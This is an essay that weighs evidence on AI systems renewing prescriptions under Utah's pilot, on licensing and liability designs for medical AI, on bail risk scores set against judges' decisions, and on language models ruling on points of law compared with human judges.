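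Utah widened the experiment in October by authorising an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state also brought in outside evaluators, which should make future results easier to trust than Doctronic's review of its own product.

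### Licensing an AI, a company or a task

Utah's agreement is temporary and covers one company. Several proposals would give AI more permanent clinical authority, but they differ on what should receive permission.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel argued in JAMA for licensing AI much as states license doctors. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether AI should treat patients without physicians, but they agree that the Food and Drug Administration's framework is "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems", as quoted in Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026). A drug remains the same molecule years after its approval, but a company can update a language model overnight and patients can ask it about anything.

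A doctor's licence is a better model for regulating AI in one respect, because it was designed for someone who learns and meets unexpected cases. But a doctor will be about as competent the day after passing an examination, while an AI might not be if its maker has changed it, so a licensing board would have to retest the AI after significant updates.

In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper on assessing generative AI somewhat as the medical profession assesses physicians. That approach would blur the old division in which the federal government regulates medical technology and the states regulate medical professionals. Doctronic already benefits from this ambiguity. Its executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states oversee, and wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought federal permission.

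The Cicero Institute, a policy group started by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, proposes licensing companies to offer AI that diagnoses, treats and prescribes without a person supervising each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the proposal, version 2.1 of the AI Clinical Services Act, a model bill for state legislatures that the institute posted in September. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa. A company would start with a two-year provisional licence and get a full one once its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".

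The state would have 90 days to decide on an application. If it missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence on the basis of its own sworn statement. This could let an untested system through because an office was short of staff, although a deadline protects companies from regulators who stall. Ninety days is also very little time to gather evidence, given that Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months. Tightening the rules later would be difficult, because any rule that materially restricted AI providers would need the support of two thirds of an advisory board whose members the governor appoints.

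The American Medical Association's governance framework, published on 13 October, would authorise an AI to perform a specific function. An AI might be allowed to renew prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs, for example, but its maker would need new evidence before it could adjust doses. The framework also uses the word "licensure", but according to a footnote this doesn't mean a licence to practise medicine.

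Of these designs, the association's fits the evidence best, because good results on one medical task are a poor guide to performance on another. It also suits physicians, who would keep every task that nobody had specifically authorised an AI to do. But it would create a lot of paperwork, since a general-purpose model that could do hundreds of tasks might need hundreds of authorisations. Patients with several problems at once would also often need care that no single authorisation covered.

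### One error under each design

Suppose a woman with heart failure takes sacubitril-valsartan, which is on Utah's list and can raise potassium to dangerous levels. A recent blood test shows that her kidneys are getting worse and her potassium is rising, but nobody has told her. She tells the AI that she has had the test and feels well. The AI renews the drug for 90 days, and she ends up in hospital.

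If her own physician had renewed the drug without looking at the test, she could name a person with a licence, a board to complain to and a malpractice insurer. With an AI, her position depends on the design:

| Design | Whom she can name | What may stand in her way |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's pilot | Doctronic | Terms of service that cap damages and require individual arbitration |
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel's licence | The AI, in a complaint to its licensing authority | A licence alone doesn't determine who pays |
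| Cicero Institute's act | The licensed company, as her healthcare provider | A cap on some damages for companies in a sandbox |
| American Medical Association's framework and liability brief | The developer, the health system or a physician, depending on who could have prevented the error | Each can blame the others |

In Utah, the agreement leaves her free to seek any legal remedy from Doctronic. The company has malpractice insurance, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires applicants to supply a policy. But Doctronic's terms of service state that using it does not create a physician–patient relationship, which a patient normally has to establish first in a malpractice case. She might persuade an arbitrator to disregard that term, but she would have to argue about it before anyone considered her claim about her potassium. The agreement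 also exempts the AI from the usual duty to keep a medical record and give her access to it, even though Doctronic promised the state that it would log every decision.

Her prescription would still carry a prescriber's name. Utah has promised not to discipline a provider who only serves as the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. That promise probably doesn't cover a physician who reviewed her request in phase one. In phase three, though, the named prescriber could be someone who didn't make the decision and won't answer to the licensing authority for it, which is nearly the reverse of a moral crumple zone and no better for the patient.

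She would start from a stronger position under the Cicero Institute's act, which recognises a provider–patient relationship between her and the AI service. She could sue the company, though its medical director would not automatically be liable for the AI's mistakes. The cap applies to non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain. If she is retired and has lost no wages, these damages could be most of her claim.

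The American Medical Association's liability brief of 29 October assigns responsibility according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. The developer might be at fault for building an AI that renews this drug without seeing the test result, or a health system for failing to connect the AI to its laboratory. A physician would be at fault only if they had a real chance to judge the case. This places blame on those who can prevent the next error, but the patient is the least able to work out who was at fault. A legislature could help by letting her claim full compensation from the company that served her, which could then recover the money from whoever caused the error. In Utah she would have less to work out, because Doctronic both built the AI and runs the service.

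### When a physician disagrees with the AI

Most medical AI still advises a physician, who can be sued. Malpractice liability generally depends on whether the physician took reasonable care, so a physician can be liable for following an AI's bad advice and is not automatically negligent for rejecting good advice. Courts have set few precedents on how an AI's advice should affect whether care counts as reasonable.

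*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in NEJM AI by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues, in which mock jurors judged simulated cases against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers varied whether an AI had agreed with the radiologist or had flagged the problem.

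When a radiologist missed a problem that the AI had flagged, jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had missed the problem too. Telling jurors how often the AI made errors also reduced the share who ruled against the radiologist, presumably because ignoring a warning is easier to excuse when the system raises many false alarms.

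Taken alone, those percentages overstate the AI's effect, because some jurors would side with a brain-damaged patient whatever the AI had found. Real jurors also hear much more evidence. In both cases the AI was right and the radiologist wrong, which is when disagreeing with the AI looks worst. But these are also the cases that reach court, because patients don't sue a radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm and spares them a needless biopsy.

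Radiologists therefore have a legal reason to accept warnings they believe are mistaken. Bernstein fears that they will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. But when an AI is clearly more accurate than its reviewer, fewer overrides may well mean fewer mistakes. Legal pressure could then improve diagnosis while making the review nearly worthless, leaving the physician there mainly to be held liable for errors.

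People seem inclined to blame the physician. Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins who found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system that adopted it, or regulators, probably because the physician appears to be in control. The experiments on shared driving mostly found a similar tendency to blame the human.

In November the American Medical Association called for state and federal laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose how well their products perform. A shield is fair for a physician who had no way to detect the error. But if it also covered a physician who approved an obviously dangerous dose without reading it, physicians would have less reason to review the AI's work. The association set a better standard in its October brief,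 which holds physicians responsible for judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

### Whether a company can be accountable

The argument for having a human decide is that someone has to answer for the decision. Nonalgorithmic, which the physician Azra Bihorac publishes, makes this argument in terms of licensing. A medical board can ask a physician to explain a decision and can impose discipline. When software makes the decision, the board can fine the company or revoke its licence, but the Cicero Institute's act protects the only physician involved from liability.

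A company can also pay for errors and explain decisions. It can probably pay more reliably than an individual if it is required to carry enough insurance. It may also explain some decisions better, because a physician who renewed a drug four months ago may remember nothing about it, while a proper log would show what the AI asked, how the patient replied and which guideline it applied. A log works well for explaining decisions made by a fixed rule, but less well for a language model's judgement, because a record of the model's output may not show why the model produced it.

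Punishment is a harder part of accountability for a company to replace. Losing a licence ends a physician's career, whereas a company may treat a fine as an ordinary expense. But the threat of punishment improves care only if it falls on someone who can change the outcome. The engineers and executives who decide whether the AI has access to blood tests have far more influence over this patient's potassium than a physician who signs hundreds of renewals. A state could require a named executive to certify the system and answer personally for that decision.

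A more serious problem is that a bad rule in Doctronic's software could affect everyone in Utah who takes the same drug, whereas a careless physician endangers only their own patients. If each patient has to go to arbitration separately, none may find out that others suffered the same error. This is a good reason to doubt that Doctronic is fully accountable now, but having a human decide isn't the only remedy. Utah could make the pilot conditional on allowing group claims, giving patients their records and publishing every confirmed error.

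So accountability doesn't require a human to make each decision, at least for compensation and explanation. Bihorac also worries that a sick patient would lose a person she can entrust herself to. That is a weak objection to automating a renewal that a physician would have signed without speaking to her. It is much stronger when a treatment has failed and she has to decide whether to try another. The Cicero Institute's act would let a licensed company's AI handle both cases.

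## Judges who set bail with risk scores

A judge who sets bail decides whether a defendant, still legally innocent, waits for trial at home or in jail. A released defendant may miss court or commit a crime. Detention takes away the defendant's liberty, and in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, the economists Arnold, Dobbie and Yang cite an estimate that it also costs defendants about $30,000 in lost earnings and government benefits. The judge therefore has to predict what the defendant would do if released, and then decide how much risk justifies jail.

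Many judges who use risk scores set bail quickly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a large mid-Atlantic city where judges generally decide from a written report before the hearing starts. The defendant appears by video from jail, the judge typically asks no questions, and the hearing takes less than five minutes. These judges work from much the same file as an algorithm would, so comparing their decisions with an algorithm's is unusually fair. For the same reason, the results may not apply to courts where judges spend time listening to defendants.

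### What goes into a risk score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, describes a test in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a score called the Public Safety Assessment. The score is based on the defendant's age and criminal history, but not their race or sex. It rates the risks of missing court and committing a new crime on six-level scales, and flags defendants who may commit a violent crime. A second formula combines these ratings with local considerations, such as the county's resources, and recommends either cash bail or release on a signature.

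The second formula includes a policy choice as well as a prediction. Two counties could give the same defendant the same risk ratings but opposite recommendations if one tolerates more missed court dates than the other.

### Algorithm against judge in New York

The best-known evidence that an algorithm could outperform bail judges comes from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on past cases, using each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. They then simulated a rule that released defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, up to a chosen number. In the simulation, the rule could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

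In the headline figures, "crime" means failing to appear in court, because New York City's judges base their decisions on whether a defendant would do so, as Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. But Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated reductions in every category of actual crime, including violent crime.

No court used the rule, and testing it on old cases is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 80 and jails 20, and 16 of the 80 miss court. An algorithm also releases 80, but it jails ten people whom the judge released and releases ten whom the judge jailed. Six of the ten it would jail missed court, so it would have prevented those six absences. The ten it would release were in jail, so nobody knows how many of them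 would have missed court. The algorithm's total could be anywhere from 10 to 20 absences, compared with the judge's 16.

Those ten might have behaved differently from released defendants with similar records. The judge may have jailed one of them for telling the police that he planned to leave town, a statement that doesn't appear in the data.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by using differences in leniency between judges. New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose each judge sees 100 defendants. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 16 miss court, and the lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 miss court. The algorithm then picks ten people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, whose court attendance is all on record. If six of those ten missed court, the algorithm ends up with 14 absences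 among 80 releases, two fewer than the strict judge had with the same number of releases. This comparison doesn't require guessing how anyone in jail would have behaved.

This shows only that the algorithm is better at choosing *additional* people to jail, because the lenient judge has already jailed ten defendants. It doesn't show what would happen if a court released people whom even lenient judges jail. To estimate the full effect of their rule, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded facts. The finding that strict judges often jail the wrong people is therefore better supported than the figures of 24.7% and 41.9%.

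Whether algorithms predict better than people depends on the conditions. Dressel and Farid found that laypeople predicted reoffending as accurately as statistical algorithms did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same result, but algorithms were more accurate on three other datasets. Their advantage was especially large when participants did not learn immediately whether each prediction was right. Judges, too, learn the outcomes late or not at all.

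### Aims that the measure leaves out

A judge who seems bad at predicting missed court dates may have had other goals. Some judges might accept several missed appearances to prevent one assault, or release a risky defendant who would otherwise lose her children. If researchers count only missed appearances, they will mistake such choices for errors.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested the aims they could measure. Besides the reductions in violent crime, they found that a rule could reduce crime or jailing while reducing racial disparities. So concern about violence or racial inequality doesn't explain why the judges did worse. The researchers couldn't test for mercy towards a parent, because the data didn't record it.

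The law may not allow that kind of mercy anyway. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider a defendant's circumstances only if they affect the risk of missing court or being arrested again. If the public wants judges to consider how detention affects defendants' children and jobs, it should change the law. Designers could then make an algorithm account for some of these effects.

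Ashesh Rambachan made a more cautious estimate with a method that looks for mistakes a judge's unknown preferences can't explain. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*, he found that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. The true share could be much higher, but it is also possible that many judges who depart from an algorithm's ranking have different aims rather than worse judgement.

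### What judges did with the scores

Risk scores have changed court decisions less than the New York simulation might suggest. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

In Kentucky, a recommendation affected judges' decisions even when it added no new information about the defendant. Judges there already saw risk scores. In June 2011 they also began to receive recommendations, but only when the score was below a cut-off, as Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023) explains. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used this change to separate the recommendation's effect from the score's. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases.

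Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that release was the official recommendation. Radiologists have a similar reason to follow an AI's warning, since jurors are harsher on those who ignore one.

Elections can push judges the other way. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. They returned to normal within a few weeks, and misconduct before trial hardly changed, so their strictness didn't make the public noticeably safer. This suggests that elections are a poor way to hold judges accountable, though judges who answered to a higher court might behave differently.

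Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing people convicted of felonies. Sentencing differs from bail because a judge may also consider punishment and mercy. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* found that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones. The state had wanted to reduce its prison population, but HDSI (2021), summarising the research for a lecture by Stevenson, reports no net reduction in imprisonment and no detectable benefit to public safety. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

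One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants. The algorithm treats youth as a risk factor because young defendants are more likely to reoffend, but many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy. The judges may have predicted the risk well and decided that it mattered less than the defendant's age. Stevenson and Doleac similarly write in their published version, from 2024, that the judges' departures from the recommendations suggest other objectives.

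### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The Dane County trial is the strongest test of whether a risk score improves judges' bail decisions. Researchers randomly chose which of 1,891 first-arrest cases would come with the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation. The results published in September 2025 cover only about 40% of the cases in the full trial.

Judges agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they couldn't see it and 75.5% when they could. But they set cash bail about equally often, in 25.2% of cases without the recommendation and 25.6% with it.

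Random assignment also helped with the missing outcomes, because it made the two groups of defendants similar. If the scores helped, judges should have released more people who stayed out of trouble, or fewer who didn't, when they saw them. Neither number differed significantly between the groups, so Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the recommendations didn't make the judges' decisions more accurate.

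The researchers also estimated that letting the recommendations take effect without a judge would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, with no clear reduction in the number of people released who were then arrested again. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judges when it decided from the same facts. Newer models might do better, but the trial gives no evidence that they would.

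These results may not contradict those from New York, because the two studies measured different things. Kleinberg and colleagues had the algorithm jail as many people as the judges did and examined which people it chose. In Dane County, the formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judges set it in about 25%. The Dane County score might rank defendants well but recommend cash bail too often because its threshold is too low.

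How the recommendations compare with the judges' decisions also depends on how one weighs an unnecessary cash bail against releasing someone who is then arrested again. The judges were clearly better if the first mistake is at least 1.78 times as bad as the second. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive. In an earlier version by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which also considered other outcomes, the threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime.

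### Which judges improve on the algorithm

Average results can hide a few judges who are better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues looked for such judges in a mid-Atlantic city, using cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's algorithm recommended detaining about 16% of defendants and releasing the rest. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They rejected about 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

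The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that a judge who preferred to release more people would not look less accurate. Overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The remaining tenth did better than the algorithm and made fairer decisions.

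The better judges had similar demographics, politics and years of experience to the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They used the information in the score in much the same way as their colleagues, so their advantage probably came from facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and in their decisions they relied too much on an out-of-state address. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

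These estimates depend heavily on the random assignment of cases and on extrapolating from lenient judges to defendants whom other judges jailed. Without the random assignment, and with only best-case and worst-case assumptions about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98%. The results are more convincing because they were similar under several other methods and definitions of misconduct.

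A court could use such findings to let only judges with a good record override the score, but it would need many cases per judge to tell skill from luck. It might be easier to record the useful facts, such as whether a defendant is mentally ill, and add them to the score. If the algorithm then used those facts better than the judges do, even the best judges might lose their advantage.

### Fairness between groups

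Developers train risk scores on records that the police helped to create. If officers patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, a Black defendant is more likely to have a record than a white defendant who behaved in the same way. He is also more likely to be arrested again after release, so a prediction of arrest may look accurate even when it overstates how much crime he commits. Missed court dates depend less directly on policing, but a defendant's record still affects the prediction of whether he will miss one.

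Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) point out that algorithms often make different predictions by race even when race isn't an input. Dane County's algorithm also left race out, but following its recommendations would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail among non-white arrestees than the judges' decisions did.

People also disagree about what would make a score fair. One common standard is that "high risk" should mean the same thing for every group. Another is that people who wouldn't reoffend should have the same chance of being wrongly labelled high risk, whatever group they belong to. Both sound reasonable, but an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both if one group is arrested more often than the other. Suppose that 40 of 100 defendants in group A would be arrested again if released, and 20 of 100 in group B:

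| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 60 | 20 |
| High-risk defendants who would be arrested again | 36 of 60 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Low-risk defendants who would be arrested again | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Defendants labelled high risk among those who would *not* be arrested again | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The labels are equally reliable for both groups, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be labelled high risk. A court could reduce that gap by using a stricter cut-off for group B or a more lenient one for group A, but then the same label would mean something different for each group. A better algorithm would make fewer mistakes of every kind, which would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

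Defenders of algorithms reply that human judges face the same conflict and read the same police records. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang argue that bail judges are especially prone to stereotypes because they are mostly untrained and decide on the spot with little information. Judges' biases are also harder to detect. An auditor can run an algorithm on thousands of old cases, changing one fact at a time, but can't do that with a judge. Estimating whether a judge is biased may take years of randomly assigned cases.

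Auditors can sometimes correct an algorithm too. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull measured how the inputs differed between white and Black defendants in New York City who were equally likely to commit misconduct, and removed those differences. The new algorithms no longer discriminated between such defendants by race, and they were also more accurate. But if the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, arrests are a biased measure of misconduct, and this correction can't remove that bias.

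The reply is a good answer to anyone who assumes that judges are fairer, but it doesn't justify trusting an unaudited score. A biased score, like a bad rule in Doctronic's software, can affect everyone in a state. Having a judge use a score can also create new unfairness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about hypothetical defendants. When the judges also saw a risk estimate, their chance of imprisoning affluent defendants fell from 59.5% to 44.4%, but their chance of imprisoning poorer defendants rose from 45.8% to 61.2%.

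### What equal prediction leaves open

If an algorithm predicts missed court dates at least as well as judges do, a court can no longer justify keeping judges on the grounds that they predict better. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges would have done better by following the algorithm's ranking. But someone still has to decide how many people to jail by choosing a cut-off in the ranking, and at present each judge does so without having to state it. A legislature could openly set one cut-off for everyone, although its members might be reluctant to state how many new crimes they expect under it.

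Equal accuracy between judges and algorithms also doesn't show that a court should jail people for what they might do. In January 2020 New York began releasing most people charged with nonviolent offences without bail, whatever their predicted risk, though lawmakers have since narrowed the reform. Dressel, one of the researchers who compared laypeople with algorithms, welcomed the release policy, arguing in an interview with Yale Scientific that nobody should lose their liberty before a fair trial because of a prediction. Her objection applies equally to predictions by judges and by algorithms, even if they are perfectly accurate.

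A court could also release low-risk defendants automatically but require a hearing before a judge for anyone the algorithm would detain, so that no algorithm could jail anyone by itself. This would protect low-risk defendants from a judge who had just heard about somebody else's violent crime, and give judges more than five minutes for each person who might go to jail. The main danger is that a judge would no longer see a low-risk defendant who had threatened a particular person, so police and pretrial staff would need a way to send such cases to a hearing. None of the studies described here tested this arrangement.

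## Judges and language models that decide points of law

Later events can partly show whether a bail decision was right, but they cannot show whether a ruling on a point of law was. A higher court may reverse the ruling, but that replaces one judge's reading of the law with another's. Anyone who compares language models with judges therefore has to choose a standard for a good ruling, and that choice can determine whether the models or the judges do better.

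### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. They varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with a precedent (an earlier ruling on the same issue) and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had expected it to matter more than the defendant. Judges upheld the lower court's decision at rates that differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character.

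Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago later gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports that precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, the opposite of the result for the 31 judges. Law students had behaved like GPT-4o in the same experiment. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) describes attempts to make the model act more like a judge by telling it to consider sympathy or asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant, an approach lawyers call *formalism*.

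GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did, but Posner and Saran hesitate to call it the better judge. They think the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because a judge can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. They also argue that, because GPT resembles students, it must be the worse judge unless students are better judges than professionals. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote this argument.

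That argument is hasty, because students may be worse than judges at running a trial or recognising a lying witness and still be right about how much a defendant's character should count in an appeal on a point of law. The judges' departures would also be easier to defend if the judges had written down their reasons, so that the losing party could challenge them.

The evidence against the judges is limited too, because 31 judges were spread over four versions of the case, or about eight per version. Spamann and Klöhn also describe the precedent as weak, so a judge could give it little weight without ignoring the law, and a model may have been wrong to give it a lot.

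### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran turned to a more technical problem. Klerman and Spamann had given the same problem to 61 federal judges in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024). A driver gives a friend a lift, they have an accident, and the injured passenger sues. The accident happened in one state, both people live in another, and the court sits in a third. The court has to decide which state's law applies, and its choice can determine whether the passenger's damages are capped.

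Klerman and Spamann varied whether the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota, whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and whether the facts made the passenger or the driver more sympathetic. Wyoming has a clear rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, and its courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. In this case, that standard pointed to the state where the driver and passenger both lived.

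The judges had 50 minutes. The overall scores below come from Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, and the judges' scores for each state come from Klerman and Spamann.

| Decisions that followed the law | 61 federal judges | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's rule | About 77% | 100% |
| South Dakota's standard | Under 50% | 100% |
| Overall | 52% | 100% |

If about half the judges were assigned to each state, the overall figure implies that only about 27% of those in South Dakota gave the expected answer. Guessing would have produced about 50%, so they can't simply have been guessing. According to a summary of *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* by Klerman and Spamann, posted by Lutzi (2023), judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to apply the older place-of-accident rule.

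Whether that was a mistake is debatable. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they add, in a passage quoted on the forum Hacker News, that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it allows. South Dakota's standard lets a court consider where the accident happened, among other factors, so a judge might in good faith give that factor the most weight.

Nearly a quarter of the judges in Wyoming departed from a rule that left them no discretion, so they don't have that excuse. Sympathy doesn't seem to explain the departures either. Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that it affected the rulings, although the judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs and sometimes avoided the cap on damages. The argument that human judges are wise to bend the rules is therefore weaker here than in the war-crimes appeal.

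GPT-5 outperformed the judges on the Wyoming version, but the test covers only one narrow problem. A Hacker News commenter objected that federal judges leave such technical questions to their clerks, so the experiment removed help that judges normally have. The original study was also public before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it may have been in the model's training data. Even so, the models are clearly improving. Some of the models that Posner and Saran tested made errors, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made none, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. Posner and Saran end by asking whether this accuracy makes language models better or worse than human judges.

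### When the rule gives an unjust result

Suppose a prisoner files an appeal two days late because the court told him the wrong deadline. Under the rule, the appeal is too late, but most people would think it unfair to reject it. Lawyers use the word *equity* for fairness that softens a rule in such a case.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash handle conflicts between law and justice. Across six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared the models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced the rule against the justice of the case, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Asking the models to consider sympathy for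 a party, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

Whoever writes a model's instructions therefore decides in advance, for every prisoner with a late appeal, whether it will be merciful. A legislature might prefer that to leaving mercy to whichever judge gets the case. But it would have to foresee the kinds of hardship that justify an exception, and equity exists largely because legislators can't. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at weighing rules against hardship.

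When the law compels a bad result, human judges can also respond in ways that a study of outcomes doesn't record. Norton says she applies the law anyway ("hold my nose and do it"), but she may announce the decision in court instead of writing an opinion, add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider its approach. She also warns lawyers early that they may not like the precedent they get, and suggests that they settle. A model could write the footnote if instructed to, but persuading the parties to settle may be harder to automate.

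The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found the same with 25 questions about what is "reasonable", a word that many legal tests rely on. The models' typical answers often fell within the range of human opinion, but they clustered tightly where people's answers were widely spread. Consistency is valuable to a defendant who would otherwise depend on drawing a lenient judge. But it also reduces the disagreement between judges that alerts higher courts to questions that need settling. If every trial court used the same model, a doubtful reading of the law could spread across the country without any court deciding differently.

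### When the law gives no single answer

The models' consistency disappears when researchers compare different models on questions the law leaves open. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked models whether a party should break a contract when paying compensation would be cheaper than keeping it. On the same facts, one model recommended breaking the contract 3.9% of the time and another 100% of the time. Telling models to act as an attorney shifted the advice of different model families in opposite directions. Rizner and Krzus conclude that a court buying legal AI is choosing between philosophies of contract law, even if it doesn't intend to. The study tested advice rather than verdicts, but a court asked to enforce such a contract would face a similar choice.

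In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), nine language models translated provisions of European Union law into formal logic, and software then searched for situations in which the translations gave different answers. The models split evenly on whether Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement. Legal commentators also disagree on this point.

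That split suggests a way to separate easy cases from hard ones. A court could put each question to models from several companies, let the models decide the questions they agree on, and send the rest to a judge. The accident case shows how this could fail, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed every time about South Dakota's standard even though many federal judges decided differently. The models may agree only because they learned from the same textbooks, so a party would still need the right to argue before a person that its case is harder than it looks.

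### Theories of what judging is

The Wyoming accident is an easy case because a clear rule gives one answer. The law gives no clear answer on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Dictionaries and common usage don't settle the question either, but a court may have to decide it. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked language models about the word in one such dispute and published an account of it. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that he found the answer helpful, although the appeal was decided on other grounds.

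In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber argues that textualists, who believe judges should apply the words of a statute rather than guess at what legislators intended, must welcome machine judges. He imagines a new republic where elected legislators write the laws and the only judge is a language model. Citizens can describe what they plan to do, and the model gives a binding answer on whether it is legal. Kieffaber argues that textualists ultimately value predictability and that no other system would be as predictable. He says American safeguards such as the separation of powers exist to limit human failings, which the model wouldn't have. He also thinks textualists shouldn't object on grounds of justice, because such objections are moral arguments.

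Binding answers in advance would help in both the Wyoming case and the trampoline case. An injured passenger could find out which state's law applies without paying a lawyer, and the two sides might settle that week. An installer who knew that the policy didn't cover the trampoline could buy other insurance.

But the designers can't use predictability to decide which answer the machine should give about the trampoline. If the government tossed a coin and published the result, that would be just as predictable. Kieffaber assumes that the machine interprets words with perfect accuracy, which presupposes that the words always have one correct reading. Textualists disagree about whether they do. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which Kieffaber cites, Supreme Court justices on both sides relied on the text of a law against sex discrimination but reached opposite conclusions about whether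 it protects gay and transgender employees. A textualist could also reply that the words matter because elected legislators chose them. When the words don't settle a case, the machine's unelected designers would be making law.

Eugene Volokh, another law professor, proposed in 2019 that people should evaluate an AI judge by its output. If experienced lawyers who don't know who wrote which opinion find the AI's as persuasive as a human judge's, he sees no need for it to reason as a person does. Models may already be close to meeting this standard. Lawfare describes a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to common hypothetical cases over answers written by fellow professors.

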